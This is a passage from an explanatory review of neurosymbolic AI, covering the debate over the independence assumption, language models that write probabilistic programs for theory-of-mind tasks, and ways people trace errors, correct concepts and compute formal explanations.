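*A-NeSI* (van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues, 2022) replaces the calculation with neural networks. It generates training examples from the rules and uses them to train a network to estimate the result of the inference. A second network proposes symbol values that would explain an answer. In the comparison by Valentin and colleagues, A-NeSI was much faster than DPNL on eight-digit numbers, taking 0.014 seconds per example against 1.9 seconds, and its accuracy of 70% was similar. On four-digit numbers it reached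 at most 66%, but its developers had reported about 93% after much longer training.

A-NeSI's inference layer is itself a network, which greatly weakens the claim that its reasoning is transparent. If it explains a sum of 3 by reading the images as 1 and 2, a person can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but checking that this reading accounts for 90% of the probability requires the calculation that A-NeSI was designed to avoid. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a thesis that includes the method, reports only that the second network "can explain simple decisions".

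EM-NeSy leaves the inference method open and changes how the network learns from it. If the correct sum is 3, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.56 / 0.62 = 0.90 for the reading 1 and 2. Training therefore moves the network's probability that the first digit is a 1 from 0.8 towards 0.90. Seibt and colleagues proved that with exact inference this produces the same corrections as the standard method. Its advantage is that it works with any program that can estimate the posterior, even one that provides no rates of change. For 100-digit addition, EM-NeSy cut training time from 36 minutes to 9 and peak memory from 91 gigabytes to 36.

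The result depends heavily on the quality of the estimate. On 4 × 4 Sudoku grids, two approximate methods reached 86% and 90%, but on 9 × 9 grids one failed and the other reached 53%. Approximation during training also changes what the network learns to classify as a 1 or a 2. A later trace can't show this change, because even an exact calculation at run time would start from the network's outputs.

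### Two lights that are never on together

Multiplying the probabilities of individual symbols assumes that they are independent once the input is known. Suppose a traffic light shows either red or green, and the parser cannot tell which, so it gives red and green a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that both are on, which never happens, and 0.25 that both are off.

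van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, used this example to argue that the assumption makes networks overconfident. If training penalises any probability of both lights being on, the product of the two probabilities has to reach zero. This requires one of them to be zero. The network therefore becomes certain that a particular light is off, even though it has no evidence about which one. They proved that the same thing happens with other rules: a network that satisfies a rule completely must be certain about enough symbols to guarantee it.

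In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) blamed the training setup instead. The earlier analysis had considered only examples that obey the rule. Faronius and Dos Martires built artificial traffic lights from images of handwritten digits, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and told the system only whether each pair obeyed the rule. When the training data included pairs that broke it, the networks learned to read both lights almost perfectly. Without such pairs, the system reported that both lights were off for every input. A single network that gave probabilities for the four joint states, and so did not assume independence, did worse. It put most of the probability on the same one of the three permitted states, regardless of which of them the images showed.

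In reply, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, chose a task in which the data cannot settle what the symbols mean. The system sees two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and learns only whether the digits differ. Swapping every 0 and 1 would give the same answers. In all 20 training runs, the model learned to answer correctly, but in 11 it had swapped the digits and was highly confident in its readings. A model that treats the digits as independent cannot express the appropriate doubt. If it gave 0 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each for both images, each of the four combinations would have a probability of 0.25, and it could not tell whether the digits differ. When they do differ, a model of the joint probabilities can give 0.5 each to "0 and 1" and "1 and 0" and still answer correctly.

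Faronius and Dos Martires showed that assuming independence does no harm, and may even help, when the training data determine the symbols. The reply showed that the assumption hides ambiguity when the data leave the symbols undetermined. The second case matters more for inspection, because a reader would take a probability of 0.99 to mean that the system had good evidence for the symbol.

The language itself does not require symbols to be independent. Faronius and Dos Martires note that a DeepProbLog program can represent any probability distribution, and the reply agrees, but adds that this takes extra variables that benchmark programs usually lack. The traffic light program is easy to change by replacing the two separate lights with one symbol whose values are red, green and off, which makes "both on" impossible. However, the designer has to know in advance which symbols depend on each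 other. Marra and colleagues also call independence a modelling choice. It remains very common, and *Moose* (2026) describes it as almost universal among systems that compile their rules into circuits.

Two other approaches do not need the designer to spot the dependence. BEARS trains several independent models that settle on different readings, then averages them. In the digit-swapping task, one model might read the digits correctly and another swap them, so the average would give weight to both readings. Neurosymbolic diffusion models start with all the symbols hidden and reveal them step by step, taking into account those already revealed. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) compared both with DeepProbLog on an addition task whose data leave some digits ambiguous. It measured calibration error, the gap between a system's stated confidence and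 how often it is right. For the digits, the error was 69 percentage points for DeepProbLog, 37 for BEARS and 5 for the better diffusion model. On a driving task with real images, the figures were 39, 16 and 19.

The diffusion model samples combinations at random instead of summing exactly over all of them. It applies the rules to each sample and chooses the most frequent answer. A trace might record that 62 out of 100 samples gave a sum of 3, and a person could check the addition in each one. But the proportions come from the network, and another run might give slightly different ones.

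### Rules that apply only during training

In all these systems except A-NeSI, the rules still take part in producing the answer. Semantic loss uses them only as a training penalty. As Marconato and colleagues describe it, one version has a network that outputs both the symbols and the answer. The penalty is

−log Σ P(c | x),

where the sum runs over all combinations that fit the rules and the correct answer. In the first digit example, the sum is 0.62 if the correct answer is 3, for a penalty of 0.48. If the correct answer is 4, the sum is only 0.14 and the penalty rises to 1.97. Training adds this penalty, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the ordinary penalty for a wrong answer.

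After training with semantic loss, the developer can discard the rules and their circuit, so the system needs less memory and produces an answer in a single pass through the network. Marconato and colleagues note that, if training succeeds completely, semantic loss and a DeepProbLog-style system teach the network equally well to follow the rules. But only the DeepProbLog-style system guarantees that each answer will fit them. With semantic loss, unfamiliar images could lead the network to output the digits 1 and 2 together with a sum of 4.

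Even when the semantic-loss network's output is consistent, its digits do not explain its sum. Both systems could output "1, 2, 3", but only DeepProbLog gets the 3 by adding the 1 and the 2. If a person corrected the second digit to 5, DeepProbLog would change the sum to 6. The semantic-loss network would still output 3, because it calculates the sum from the images and not from the digits it reports. A developer could apply the addition rule to the network's output to catch sums that do not match the digits, but this would not show how the network arrived at its answer.

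## What stays visible when a language model writes the probabilistic model?

In the kitchen alarm, a person decided in advance that breaking glass at night means either a burglar or the cat. In most of the pipelines so far, someone likewise wrote the rules, hypotheses and vocabulary before the first input arrived, so BIP-ALM can reason about cupcakes in cabinets but not about a canoe race. In newer systems, a language model writes a probabilistic model for each problem as it comes up. These systems can handle situations that nobody planned for, but a network now also supplies rules and numbers that people used to write. How much a reader can still check depends on which parts of the calculation the language model supplies.

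### A written world and a conventional engine

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, which does more of its work in ordinary code than the other systems here. It takes a simple animation of a figure walking across a grid and a written description of the rules, and estimates what the figure wants or believes, or how difficult it finds each kind of terrain.

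A vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, first translates the description into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. The translation lists the kinds of objects, the facts that can hold about them, and what each action requires and changes. Gemini then writes a short configuration for the figure, covering its possible goals, whether it can see the whole map, the possible penalty for each move, and how consistently it chooses good moves. Finally, Gemini turns each frame of the animation into PDDL facts, and the system works out which action leads from one frame to the next.

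A Bayesian engine then lists every combination of goal, reward, cost and initial belief, and gives each one a weight. At each step, it considers every move the figure could make and searches for the shortest route from there to the goal. It converts the lengths of these routes into probabilities with the same kind of formula as the household robot's, and multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of the move the figure actually made.

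A person can therefore look up the reasons for the likelihoods. Suppose the best route that starts with a step to the left has a cost of 6, and the best one that starts to the right has a cost of 8. At a temperature of 1, the figure goes left with a probability of 0.88. At a temperature of 4, which stands for a more erratic figure, the probability is 0.62. The engine calculates both probabilities, but the language model sets the temperature, with 1 as the default in its instructions. The language model also writes the list of possible costs, and the engine can only use costs from that list. Anyone who reads the lists can spot what is probably a slip in one of the samples in the instructions, which gives a cost of 1 for moving up, down or left on white ground and a cost of 4 for moving right.

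Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS with people on two older experiments and five versions of a maze game. In one of the older experiments, a student chooses between food trucks, some out of sight. In the other, an astronaut crosses coloured terrain and may pick up packages on the way. In the maze game, a player heads for one of several gems and needs keys to open the doors in between. The table gives the correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The fourth column shows a version that produced the same kind of symbols but had Gemini answer from them directly, without the engine. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, worked from the animation and the description alone.

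| Task | Scenes | LIRAS | Symbols without the engine | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 78 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 78 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 47 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 47 | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze: a key opens one door of its colour | 32 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze: each door needs two keys | 16 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
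| Maze: keys are reusable | 16 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze: keys open doors of another colour | 16 | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Maze: two players | 30 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

On the maze tasks, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. This result measures agreement with human opinion rather than accuracy against a known truth. Hand-built models of rational agents had already fitted the two older experiments well, so one could expect an engine of the same kind to do well on them if the language model set it up correctly.

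The version without the engine matters most for inspection. Across the nine rows, Gemini's average correlation was 0.17 without any symbols, 0.24 with them and 0.77 once the engine did the inference. Writing out a good model of the situation did little to help Gemini reason with it. A stronger language model might have used the symbols better, but Ying and colleagues did not test one in that role. The version without the engine could still show a reader the same map, goals and costs as the full system, and the reader could not tell from them that the answer had come from somewhere else. The semantic-loss network's digits had the same weakness.

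With the engine in place, a reader can follow the effect of a change in the rules. In one animation, the player walks up a few steps and turns right. When each key worked only once, people and LIRAS both rated gem B the player's most likely goal, because a player who wanted any other gem would have fetched the nearer keys on the left. When keys were reusable, a single key on the right could open both doors on the way to gem A, so people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. The other models still rated B most likely.

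The parsing needed the most help. When Ying and colleagues asked for a description of that whole animation, Gemini's description had the player moving down one square and then up one, and GPT-4o's had the player collecting two blue keys, one on each side. They therefore had the model read each frame one grid cell at a time, which they describe as a workaround for unreliable vision models rather than part of the design. This method needs a grid, so it will not carry over to a scene such as a kitchen. LIRAS also discards any output that fails to run and retries until the whole pipeline completes. This removes syntax errors but does not catch mistakes such as a missing wall in a map, because the map still runs.

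### A program with its assumptions written down

LIRAS can use one engine for every problem because each involves somebody moving towards a goal. For other problems, the language model has to write the causes and their probabilities too. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents a design for this called a Model Synthesis Architecture, which writes a probabilistic program for each problem. The program describes a random process that could have produced the data, so that a general algorithm can infer the hidden causes.

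Each problem is a short report on a tournament in tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon, with the results of some matches and questions about how strong an athlete is, how hard the athlete tried in a particular match, and who would win the next one. The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first translates each result and question into a line of code, using functions that don't exist yet. It then writes down background knowledge in plain English, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, along with a list of which variables depend on which. From all this it writes the full program, which defines the missing functions. At the earlier stages the language model scores several candidates and keeps the best, but the only test for the finished program is whether it runs.

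The last stage is rejection sampling, which is slow but easy to understand. The computer uses the program to generate random tournaments and throws away those whose results differ from the reported ones. If 1,000 tournaments are left and one team wins the next match in 640 of them, its probability of winning is 0.64.

The program's numbers are visible. For canoe racing, the language model wrote that stronger athletes probably tend to put in extra effort, and the program encodes this as a 0.05 chance of low effort for strong athletes, 0.8 for weak ones and 0.2 for the rest. In another program, an energy drink multiplies an athlete's pulling strength by 1.3, and a pulled shoulder muscle multiplies it by 0.7. An athlete with a normal strength of 50 who has had the drink pulls with 65 and beats an opponent who pulls with 60. If the drink's multiplier were 1.1, the athlete would pull with 55 and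 lose. A reader can find and change the number that decides the match, but will find no reason for 1.3 except that the language model wrote it.

Reading the code can also expose a bad translation. One report mentioned that a canoeist called Quinn was new to the sport, and the background text said that such racers put in less effort and are "probably less strong". The program then defined an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength both fall below set thresholds, which rules out beginners who are strong or try hard. Wong and colleagues found other errors by reading programs. Some programs did not average the rowers' speeds, as the background text required. Others did not carry injuries over to later matches until the system received ready-made functions for "before" and "after". The people who found these errors had designed the system and knew the programming language, so their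 success is weak evidence about what other readers would find.

Three experiments compared the programs' answers with people's. In the first, 78 participants read reports that spelled out how strength and effort affect the result. In the second, 80 participants had to supply most of that themselves. For the third, 20 people invented new details, such as the energy drink, and another 20 judged the extended reports. Participants answered each question with five clicks on a scale and could spread the clicks out to express doubt. In all three experiments, the programs' answers generally matched people's about as closely as two random halves of the participants matched each other.

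Llama alone, with or without written reasoning steps, usually matched people less well. The gap was widest in the third experiment, where no program written in advance could have included the invented details. In the biathlon, the approaches did about equally well. Wong and colleagues tentatively suggest that Llama gave too much weight to surprises, so a single defeat could outweigh everything else known about a fast athlete. They expect newer reasoning models to do better alone, but also to write better programs.

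For each report, the system wrote ten programs to stand for ten people. The instructions always included sample programs for the other two sports, and the results stuck closely to those samples. The programs' answers varied less than people's did. Programs adapted from the same samples can easily share a mistake, so agreement among them does not show that their assumptions are sound.

### Asking the network how likely an action is

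In both designs, a computer derives the likelihoods from written rules or numbers. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMP, built for scenes with two people in a household. LIMP instead gets the likelihoods directly from a language model, as BIP-ALM does. BIP-ALM needed a model fine-tuned on its own predicates, whereas LIMP describes everything in ordinary sentences and uses GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

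Its questions concern whether one person is helping or hindering the other. A hypothesis H has three parts: what the person believes about the apartment, whether the person wants to help or hinder, and what the person thinks the other one wants. The posterior is

P(H | a, u, s₀) ∝ P(H) × ∏ [π(aₜ | past, s₀, H) × π(uₜ | past, s₀, H)]

Here aₜ is what the person does at step t, uₜ is what the person says, s₀ is the state of the apartment at the start, and "past" covers everything both people have done and said so far. GPT-4o supplies both factors in the bracket. In one example, a person has just put a potato in the fridge and wants to hinder somebody looking for it. GPT-4o rates this person as likely to walk towards the table but unlikely to tell the other person about the potato in the fridge.

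Shi and colleagues give a good argument for using a language model this way. They point out that the model can write a lie for a character who wants to mislead somebody much more easily than it can detect from a scene that somebody is lying. Bayes' rule lets the system use the easier task to solve the harder one. Their results support this. LIMP answered 76.6% of questions correctly, compared with 55.3% without inverse planning. GPT-4o alone scored 53.2%, even with a correct list of the actions, and people scored 93.5%.

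LIMP's record of events is harder to trust. When a hand hides an object, the vision model may report only that someone "grabs some object", and GPT-4o then fills in the likely object from the text, for example juice. This raised the accuracy of the recorded actions from 54.4% to 86.6%. But unless the system marks its guesses, a reader can't tell whether the juice was visible. The method also can't remove actions that the vision model wrongly reported, such as taking something from a fridge that a person only opened and closed. LIMP has no variable for what one person thinks the other believes about the apartment. It gives GPT-4o the whole history instead, so any reasoning about that happens inside the network.

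### When the structure is a proposal too

LIMP's designers still chose its three variables, but in *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) the language model chooses the variables too. AutoToM starts with the most recent moment in a story and a small set of variables that GPT-4o selects as necessary. GPT-4o proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable, and the system drops the implausible ones. GPT-4o then estimates every conditional probability in the probabilistic model, such as the probability of an action given a goal and a belief. The system combines these estimates into a posterior for the answer using ordinary arithmetic.

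If the result isn't good enough, AutoToM tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or one person's view of another's mind, and then includes earlier moments. It scores a model M for a question q by

U(M, q) = −H(P(q | X)) − α|M|

where X stands for the observed facts. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and ln 2, or about 0.693, when two answers are equally likely. |M| is the number of hidden mental variables, and α is 0.02, so each variable costs a little. The search can stop once U reaches −0.693.

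In the main example, a florist called Kavya has seen fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles the petals without her knowledge, and she then starts to arrange the roses into a bouquet. The task is to infer whether she believes they are fresh or damaged. The first model contains the state of the roses, what Kavya observes and what she believes. It leaves open whether she saw the damage, so it gives "fresh" a probability of 0.50. Its utility is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, just below the threshold. The system then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would probably not use roses she knew to be damaged, so the probability of "fresh" rises to 0.97 and the utility to −0.135 − 0.06 = −0.195.

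The new variables improve the model, and a reader can see why they help. But the formula rewards only confidence and small size. It doesn't measure whether the model is right or how well it accounts for what happened. The threshold is also low. It equals the score of a model with no hidden variables that gives two answers equal probability. A model with three hidden variables passes if it gives one of two answers a probability of at least about 0.67.

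More seriously, AutoToM will not add a variable that makes it less certain, even if the doubt is justified. In the earlier example, Emily walked past a wine glass, and the probability that she wanted the cupcake instead was 0.87. Suppose that adding a variable for whether she noticed the glass would lower this to 0.69. The entropy would rise from 0.39 to 0.62, and the penalty for the extra variable would reduce the utility by another 0.02, so AutoToM would leave the variable out. The reader would see a simple model and a high probability, with no sign that the search had rejected a reason for doubt. The variable would appear only if GPT-4o had included it in the first proposal.

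This may do little harm on benchmarks, where AutoToM was nearly as accurate overall as a version with models specified by hand. But a more confident model is often better there because benchmark questions usually have one answer that the story clearly supports, and questions in ordinary life may not.

The language model's probabilities can also be wrong without causing any visible error when Bayes' rule is applied. AutoToM's instructions ask GPT-4o to judge whether a statement is "A) Likely" or "B) Unlikely", and the numbers presumably reflect how strongly it favours A. For an action, the instructions add that anything possible but uncertain counts as likely. True likelihoods, however, must sum to 1 across all the actions a person could take. If Mark has no idea which of five containers holds a salmon, the chance that he opens the microwave first is 0.2. If he is sure the salmon is in the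 microwave, the chance is near 1. The action therefore favours the second hypothesis by about five to one. But opening the microwave is possible in both cases, so a network that follows the instructions might give 0.90 and 0.95. The ratio would then be only 1.06, and most of the evidence would be lost.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the explicit model lets users "examine and diagnose the model inference", and to some extent it does. The arithmetic produces the answer from the displayed variables, unlike in the version of LIRAS without its engine. A user can see that the first florist model left out what Kavya was doing, and could add it by hand. AutoToM also breaks each problem into small questions, making about 30 calls to the language model per problem on average. A person can usually judge whether a florist would put roses she thinks are damaged into an anniversary bouquet without knowing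 how GPT-4o arrived at its estimate.

Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of mistake, and the display makes some easier to see than others. An irrelevant hypothesis is easy to notice. A reader will notice a missing variable only by thinking of it independently. A poor likelihood, which they say can occur when several hypotheses are similar, looks like any other number. They support their case with worked examples, not with a test of whether users find such mistakes.

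### Generated models in 2026

Restricting the language in which the models are written can reduce what a reader has to check. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, discuss memo, a small programming language for models of other minds, with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". Cognitive scientists write memo programs by hand. The paper mainly aims to describe how people reason about each other, but it also explains a practical benefit of specialised languages. A program in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics, can't misapply Bayes' rule by ignoring a dependence between variables, because Stan applies the rule automatically. It is also likely to be shorter than the same analysis in Python. If a language model wrote in a language of this kind, a reader could concentrate on the program's assumptions about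 the people involved, though an unexplained number such as 0.8 would be no better justified.

In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) use a very different kind of probability. They take an ordinary program written by a language model and turn its digits and operators back into random choices, weighted by the probabilities the network gave the alternatives while writing. In one example, a model asked to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime wrote 0 + 2. The method can redraw the 0, so some of the new programs contain the correct sum, 2 + 2. This gives more attempts for one run of the network.

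The result is a probabilistic program whose probabilities describe the network's output rather than the problem. In the canoe program, 0.05 is an assumption about strong athletes, which a rowing coach could dispute. In Garg and colleagues' program, a 0.05 attached to a digit only measures how likely the network was to write that digit. Their proof that the samples follow the network's distribution assumes that later parts of the program don't depend on the redrawn symbols. Real programs often break this assumption. If a program sets the number of groups to 3 and later divides by 3, redrawing only the first 3 produces code that contradicts itself.

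Generated programs can also be used only for training. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 14,912 scenarios about sports, healthcare and other subjects, with a probabilistic program for each. The posteriors from these programs then served as training targets for two small language models. The trained models answer directly, much as a network trained with semantic loss does, so there is no program to read when they answer a question.

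The training did change how the models express uncertainty. Before it, Llama 3 8B tended to put its probability on round numbers such as multiples of ten. Afterwards, its answers were spread more like a program's posterior. To check whether it reasoned consistently, the researchers edited one scenario so that a player called Jamal looked stronger with each change. The trained model's estimates of his strength rose throughout, while the original model's levelled off sooner. Such a test can show that the answers change sensibly with the evidence, but not how the network produces them.

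The quality of the training targets is also an open question. If a program contains a mistaken assumption, training copies the mistake into a network, where nobody can find it by reading. Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with some from the Model Synthesis Architecture and found that the posteriors agreed closely. But language models wrote both sets, and the newer method builds on the older one, so the two could share errors.

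A trained network can have a readable middle stage if its designers build one in. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict where simulated pedestrians are going, with separate outputs for which of 24 places they like and which they believe are open. A person can change one of these values and rerun the last part of the network. Marking a place as closed in a pedestrian's beliefs made it a less probable destination, although the effect was not simple. No language model writes anything here, and the vocabulary is fixed, so the network cannot represent a pedestrian who wants to go to a twenty-fifth place.

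## What can be traced, corrected and checked once the symbols are explicit?

A readable middle stage lets people change a symbol by hand, as in the pedestrian model. It also lets them trace a failure to one stage, calculate which symbols were enough to settle an answer, and block an action that would break a rule. Marra and colleagues add that developers could use people's corrections to train the system further, so that it doesn't repeat a mistake on similar inputs.

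### Finding the stage that failed

A pipeline can go wrong because the parser misreads the input, the rules are wrong, or the inference is only approximate. An exact solver removes the last possibility. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates written problems into formal code for exact solvers. Nearly all the system's errors arose in the language model's steps. With GPT-4o, most errors occurred because the code ran but encoded the problem incorrectly, or because the model misread the solver's result.

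In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) counted failures by stage for an agent doing simulated household tasks. A vision-language model explores the rooms and builds a record of facts such as INSIDE(apple, fridge). It records an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. A language model then plans from the record alone. Averaged over three model sizes, 2.3% of tasks in one simulator failed because the record was wrong or incomplete, and none failed in planning. In a harder simulator, the figures were 4.5% and 1.0%. Typically, the vision-language model had overlooked something small, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop.

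The same models also tried the tasks without a record, choosing each action directly from the current image. In the harder simulator, 39.8% of tasks then failed because an action could not be carried out as intended, and 48.8% failed because the agent never reached the goal. These figures don't show how often the models misperceived the room, because they produced no record of what they detected there.

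Whether an error is attributed to the parser depends on which symbols the system has. In *NSDL* (2026), a system for planning the work of several robots, a trained model identifies what is in the scene and a solver builds the schedule. Of 560 test cases, 289 succeeded. The solver rejected one case, 18 plans were too long, 143 did not achieve the goal, and 109 contained a step that was impossible in the simulator, though the solver had accepted all 109 plans. In 55 of them, the plan had a robot take something out of a closed cabinet, and in 24 the model had invented an object. The paper counts the closed-cabinet errors as the model's misjudgements, but only because the system has no symbol for where a robot takes an object from. With that symbol, the solver could have caught these errors.

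Replacing one stage and leaving the other alone can also locate a fault. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, did this with puzzles that require a system to infer a rule from a few pictures. One model described each picture in words, and a model then used the descriptions to help solve the puzzle. This setup only loosely resembles a neurosymbolic pipeline, since the second stage was also a neural model and still received the pictures. The table shows how the researchers classified the errors in samples of 50 puzzles after reading the models' written reasoning. In the ACRE puzzles, which ask what activates a board, the older model LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning in both columns.

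| Errors in 50 puzzles | Mini-ARC: GPT-4o in one stage | Mini-ARC: GPT-4o in two stages | ACRE: LLaVA describes | ACRE: GPT-4o describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 39 | 24 | 25 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 5 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 44 | 37 | 32 | 9 |

Better descriptions raised LLaVA's accuracy on the full set of ACRE puzzles from 34.5% to 82.5%, so perception had been its main problem. Wang and colleagues, like Albinhassan and colleagues, assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong. In the Mini-ARC columns, the two-stage version had 15 fewer perception errors but only 7 fewer errors in total, because more puzzles now failed at the reasoning step. Attributing most failures to the parser therefore doesn't show that the rest of the system would work if the parser were perfect.

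If a network also judges the inference steps, its judgments introduce further errors. *TV-TREES* (Sanders, Weir and Van Durme, 2024) answered questions about television clips by splitting a claim into smaller claims until a line of dialogue or a video frame supported each one, producing a tree that a person can read. The researchers examined 120 complete trees that led to wrong answers. In 52%, the evidence was at fault, such as a misread frame or an invented inference from the dialogue. In another 26%, a network had wrongly accepted that one statement followed from another. A reader can find such a step, but only by checking every branch.

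### Overwriting a wrong symbol

Finding a wrong symbol is more useful if a person can fix it. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) made this kind of correction a main argument for the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One of their models graded the severity of knee arthritis from x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. A large network predicted ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and a small network calculated the grade from those values. A person can correct the model by replacing a predicted value with the true one and rerunning only the small network. Correcting two features reduced the typical error (root mean square) from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

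Another model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. In some versions, the final stage received raw scores instead of "yes" or "no", so a correction had to be converted into a score. Koh and colleagues replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of that attribute's scores in training, and a "no" with the 5th. They also corrected related attributes together, since a person who sees a red wing can also tell whether it is black or brown. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected.

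How much corrections help depends on how the model was trained. If the final stage learns from true features, it benefits most from corrections but does slightly worse without them. If it learns from predicted features, it adapts to the parser's usual output and gets no training on true values. In one x-ray model, training gave little weight to predicting the features accurately. Replacing the predicted values with the true ones made the model's grades slightly less accurate, presumably because the final stage had learned to use values that no longer measured the features they were named after.

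This problem persists. In *SL-CBM*'s (2026) comparison on the bird photographs, only one of three types of model improved when given true values, and the other two got worse. Other recent results look better. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with each additional group of corrected features. Models restricted to yes-or-no features started much lower and gained little from the first few corrections, although they eventually became accurate. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a second route to the answer that bypasses the named features. On a bird dataset with an incomplete list of attributes, its accuracy still passed 90% once all the listed ones were correct. But Koh and colleagues had warned that such a route prevents clean correction of a single feature, because information about that feature may also reach the answer through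 the second route.

Corrections might also raise accuracy just by increasing some of the numbers, whatever they stand for. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They raised the value of each feature that automatic labels marked as present, and accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1%. The edits fixed 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled 2.7% of the right ones. When they shuffled the labels so that the edits hit the wrong features, accuracy fell to 81.1%. The contrast was much larger on bird photographs, where matching edits raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% and shuffled edits lowered it to 53.5%. What the numbers stand for clearly matters, but the size of the gain is less certain, because the labelling program searched the training images only for features associated with the correct class. If it did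 the same for the test images, the corrections revealed part of the answer.

In these experiments, a dataset or a program supplied the corrections. People make mistakes, and *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) simulated some by entering wrong values. A model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy when every feature was correct, and a few wrong entries did little harm. Models trained on noisy labels were more fragile, and even slight errors in the corrections caused a marked further loss of accuracy. Most real datasets have labels of doubtful quality. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on these models and found that 72 used the bird photographs, whose attribute labels are noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

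Correction also takes time. For models that answer easy cases and pass the rest to a person, Skirzyński and colleagues propose the measure

work saved = share of cases answered − average share of symbols a person checks per case.

In one illustration, a model that has to meet an accuracy target can answer 20% of cases alone, and 40% if people verify the symbols it predicts with low confidence. If people check an average of 5% of the symbols, the work saved rises from 20% to 35%. If they check 25%, the work saved falls to 15%, and they would do better to handle the difficult cases themselves.

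### The smallest set that settles an answer

A trace can include many symbols that made no difference. A formal explanation keeps only what is needed to guarantee the answer. For an input v with answer c, it is a set S of features such that

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then the system's answer for x is c,

and no feature can leave S without breaking the guarantee.

In *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024) calculate such sets in two steps, working back from the answer. In one example, the system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 above 101, and concludes that the upper one is not greater. A solver assumes that the upper number is greater and looks for the fewest digits that contradict this. The first digit of each number is enough, because an upper number starting with 0 is at most 3 and a lower number starting with 1 is at least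 4, whatever the other four digits are.

This leaves two images to explain instead of six. For each, a program that verifies neural networks looks for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's reading of the digit. It tries removing pixels from the set, starting with the dark ones near the edge, and keeps those whose removal could change the reading.

The hardest test was a puzzle on a 5 × 5 grid of pictures, with 10,000 pixels in total. The system had to find the length of the shortest path from a figure to a flag that avoided eight ghosts. The table compares formal explanations with SHAP, a common method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to an answer, without guarantees. The last row shows results for a single large network that predicts the path length directly from the image.

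| Explanation | Average pixels | Squares involved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, valid for all images | 1,617 | 4.4 of 25 | 8 minutes |
| Formal, valid for similar images | 1,033 | 4.4 of 25 | 10 minutes |
| Solver for the rules, SHAP for the pixels | 1,728 | 4.4 of 25 | 1 second |
| SHAP for the whole pipeline | 456 | 25 of 25 | almost 21 hours |
| SHAP for a single network | 7,038 | 25 of 25 | 5 minutes |

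The explanation with the fewest pixels is the least useful because it scatters them over every square. Most of the improvement comes from the explicit rules, which show that about four squares matter, so the rest need no explanation. The rules also keep the networks small enough to verify. The network in this puzzle has a single hidden layer of 128 units and classifies one square at a time, whereas the single networks that matched the pipelines' accuracy were too large for the verification program. It is not yet known whether the second step would work for a parser that reads ordinary photographs, but the solver's step does not depend on the parser's size.

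Such a set is sufficient, but other sets may be too. If the car in the traffic example detects a red light and a pedestrian, either symbol alone guarantees that it will stop. An explanation that mentions only the light is formally complete, but a reader may conclude that the system missed the pedestrian. The guarantee also covers only the system's behaviour, not whether its symbols match the scene. If the network mistakes a 7 for a 1, the method will correctly identify the pixels that cause the mistake.

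### Blocking an action before it happens

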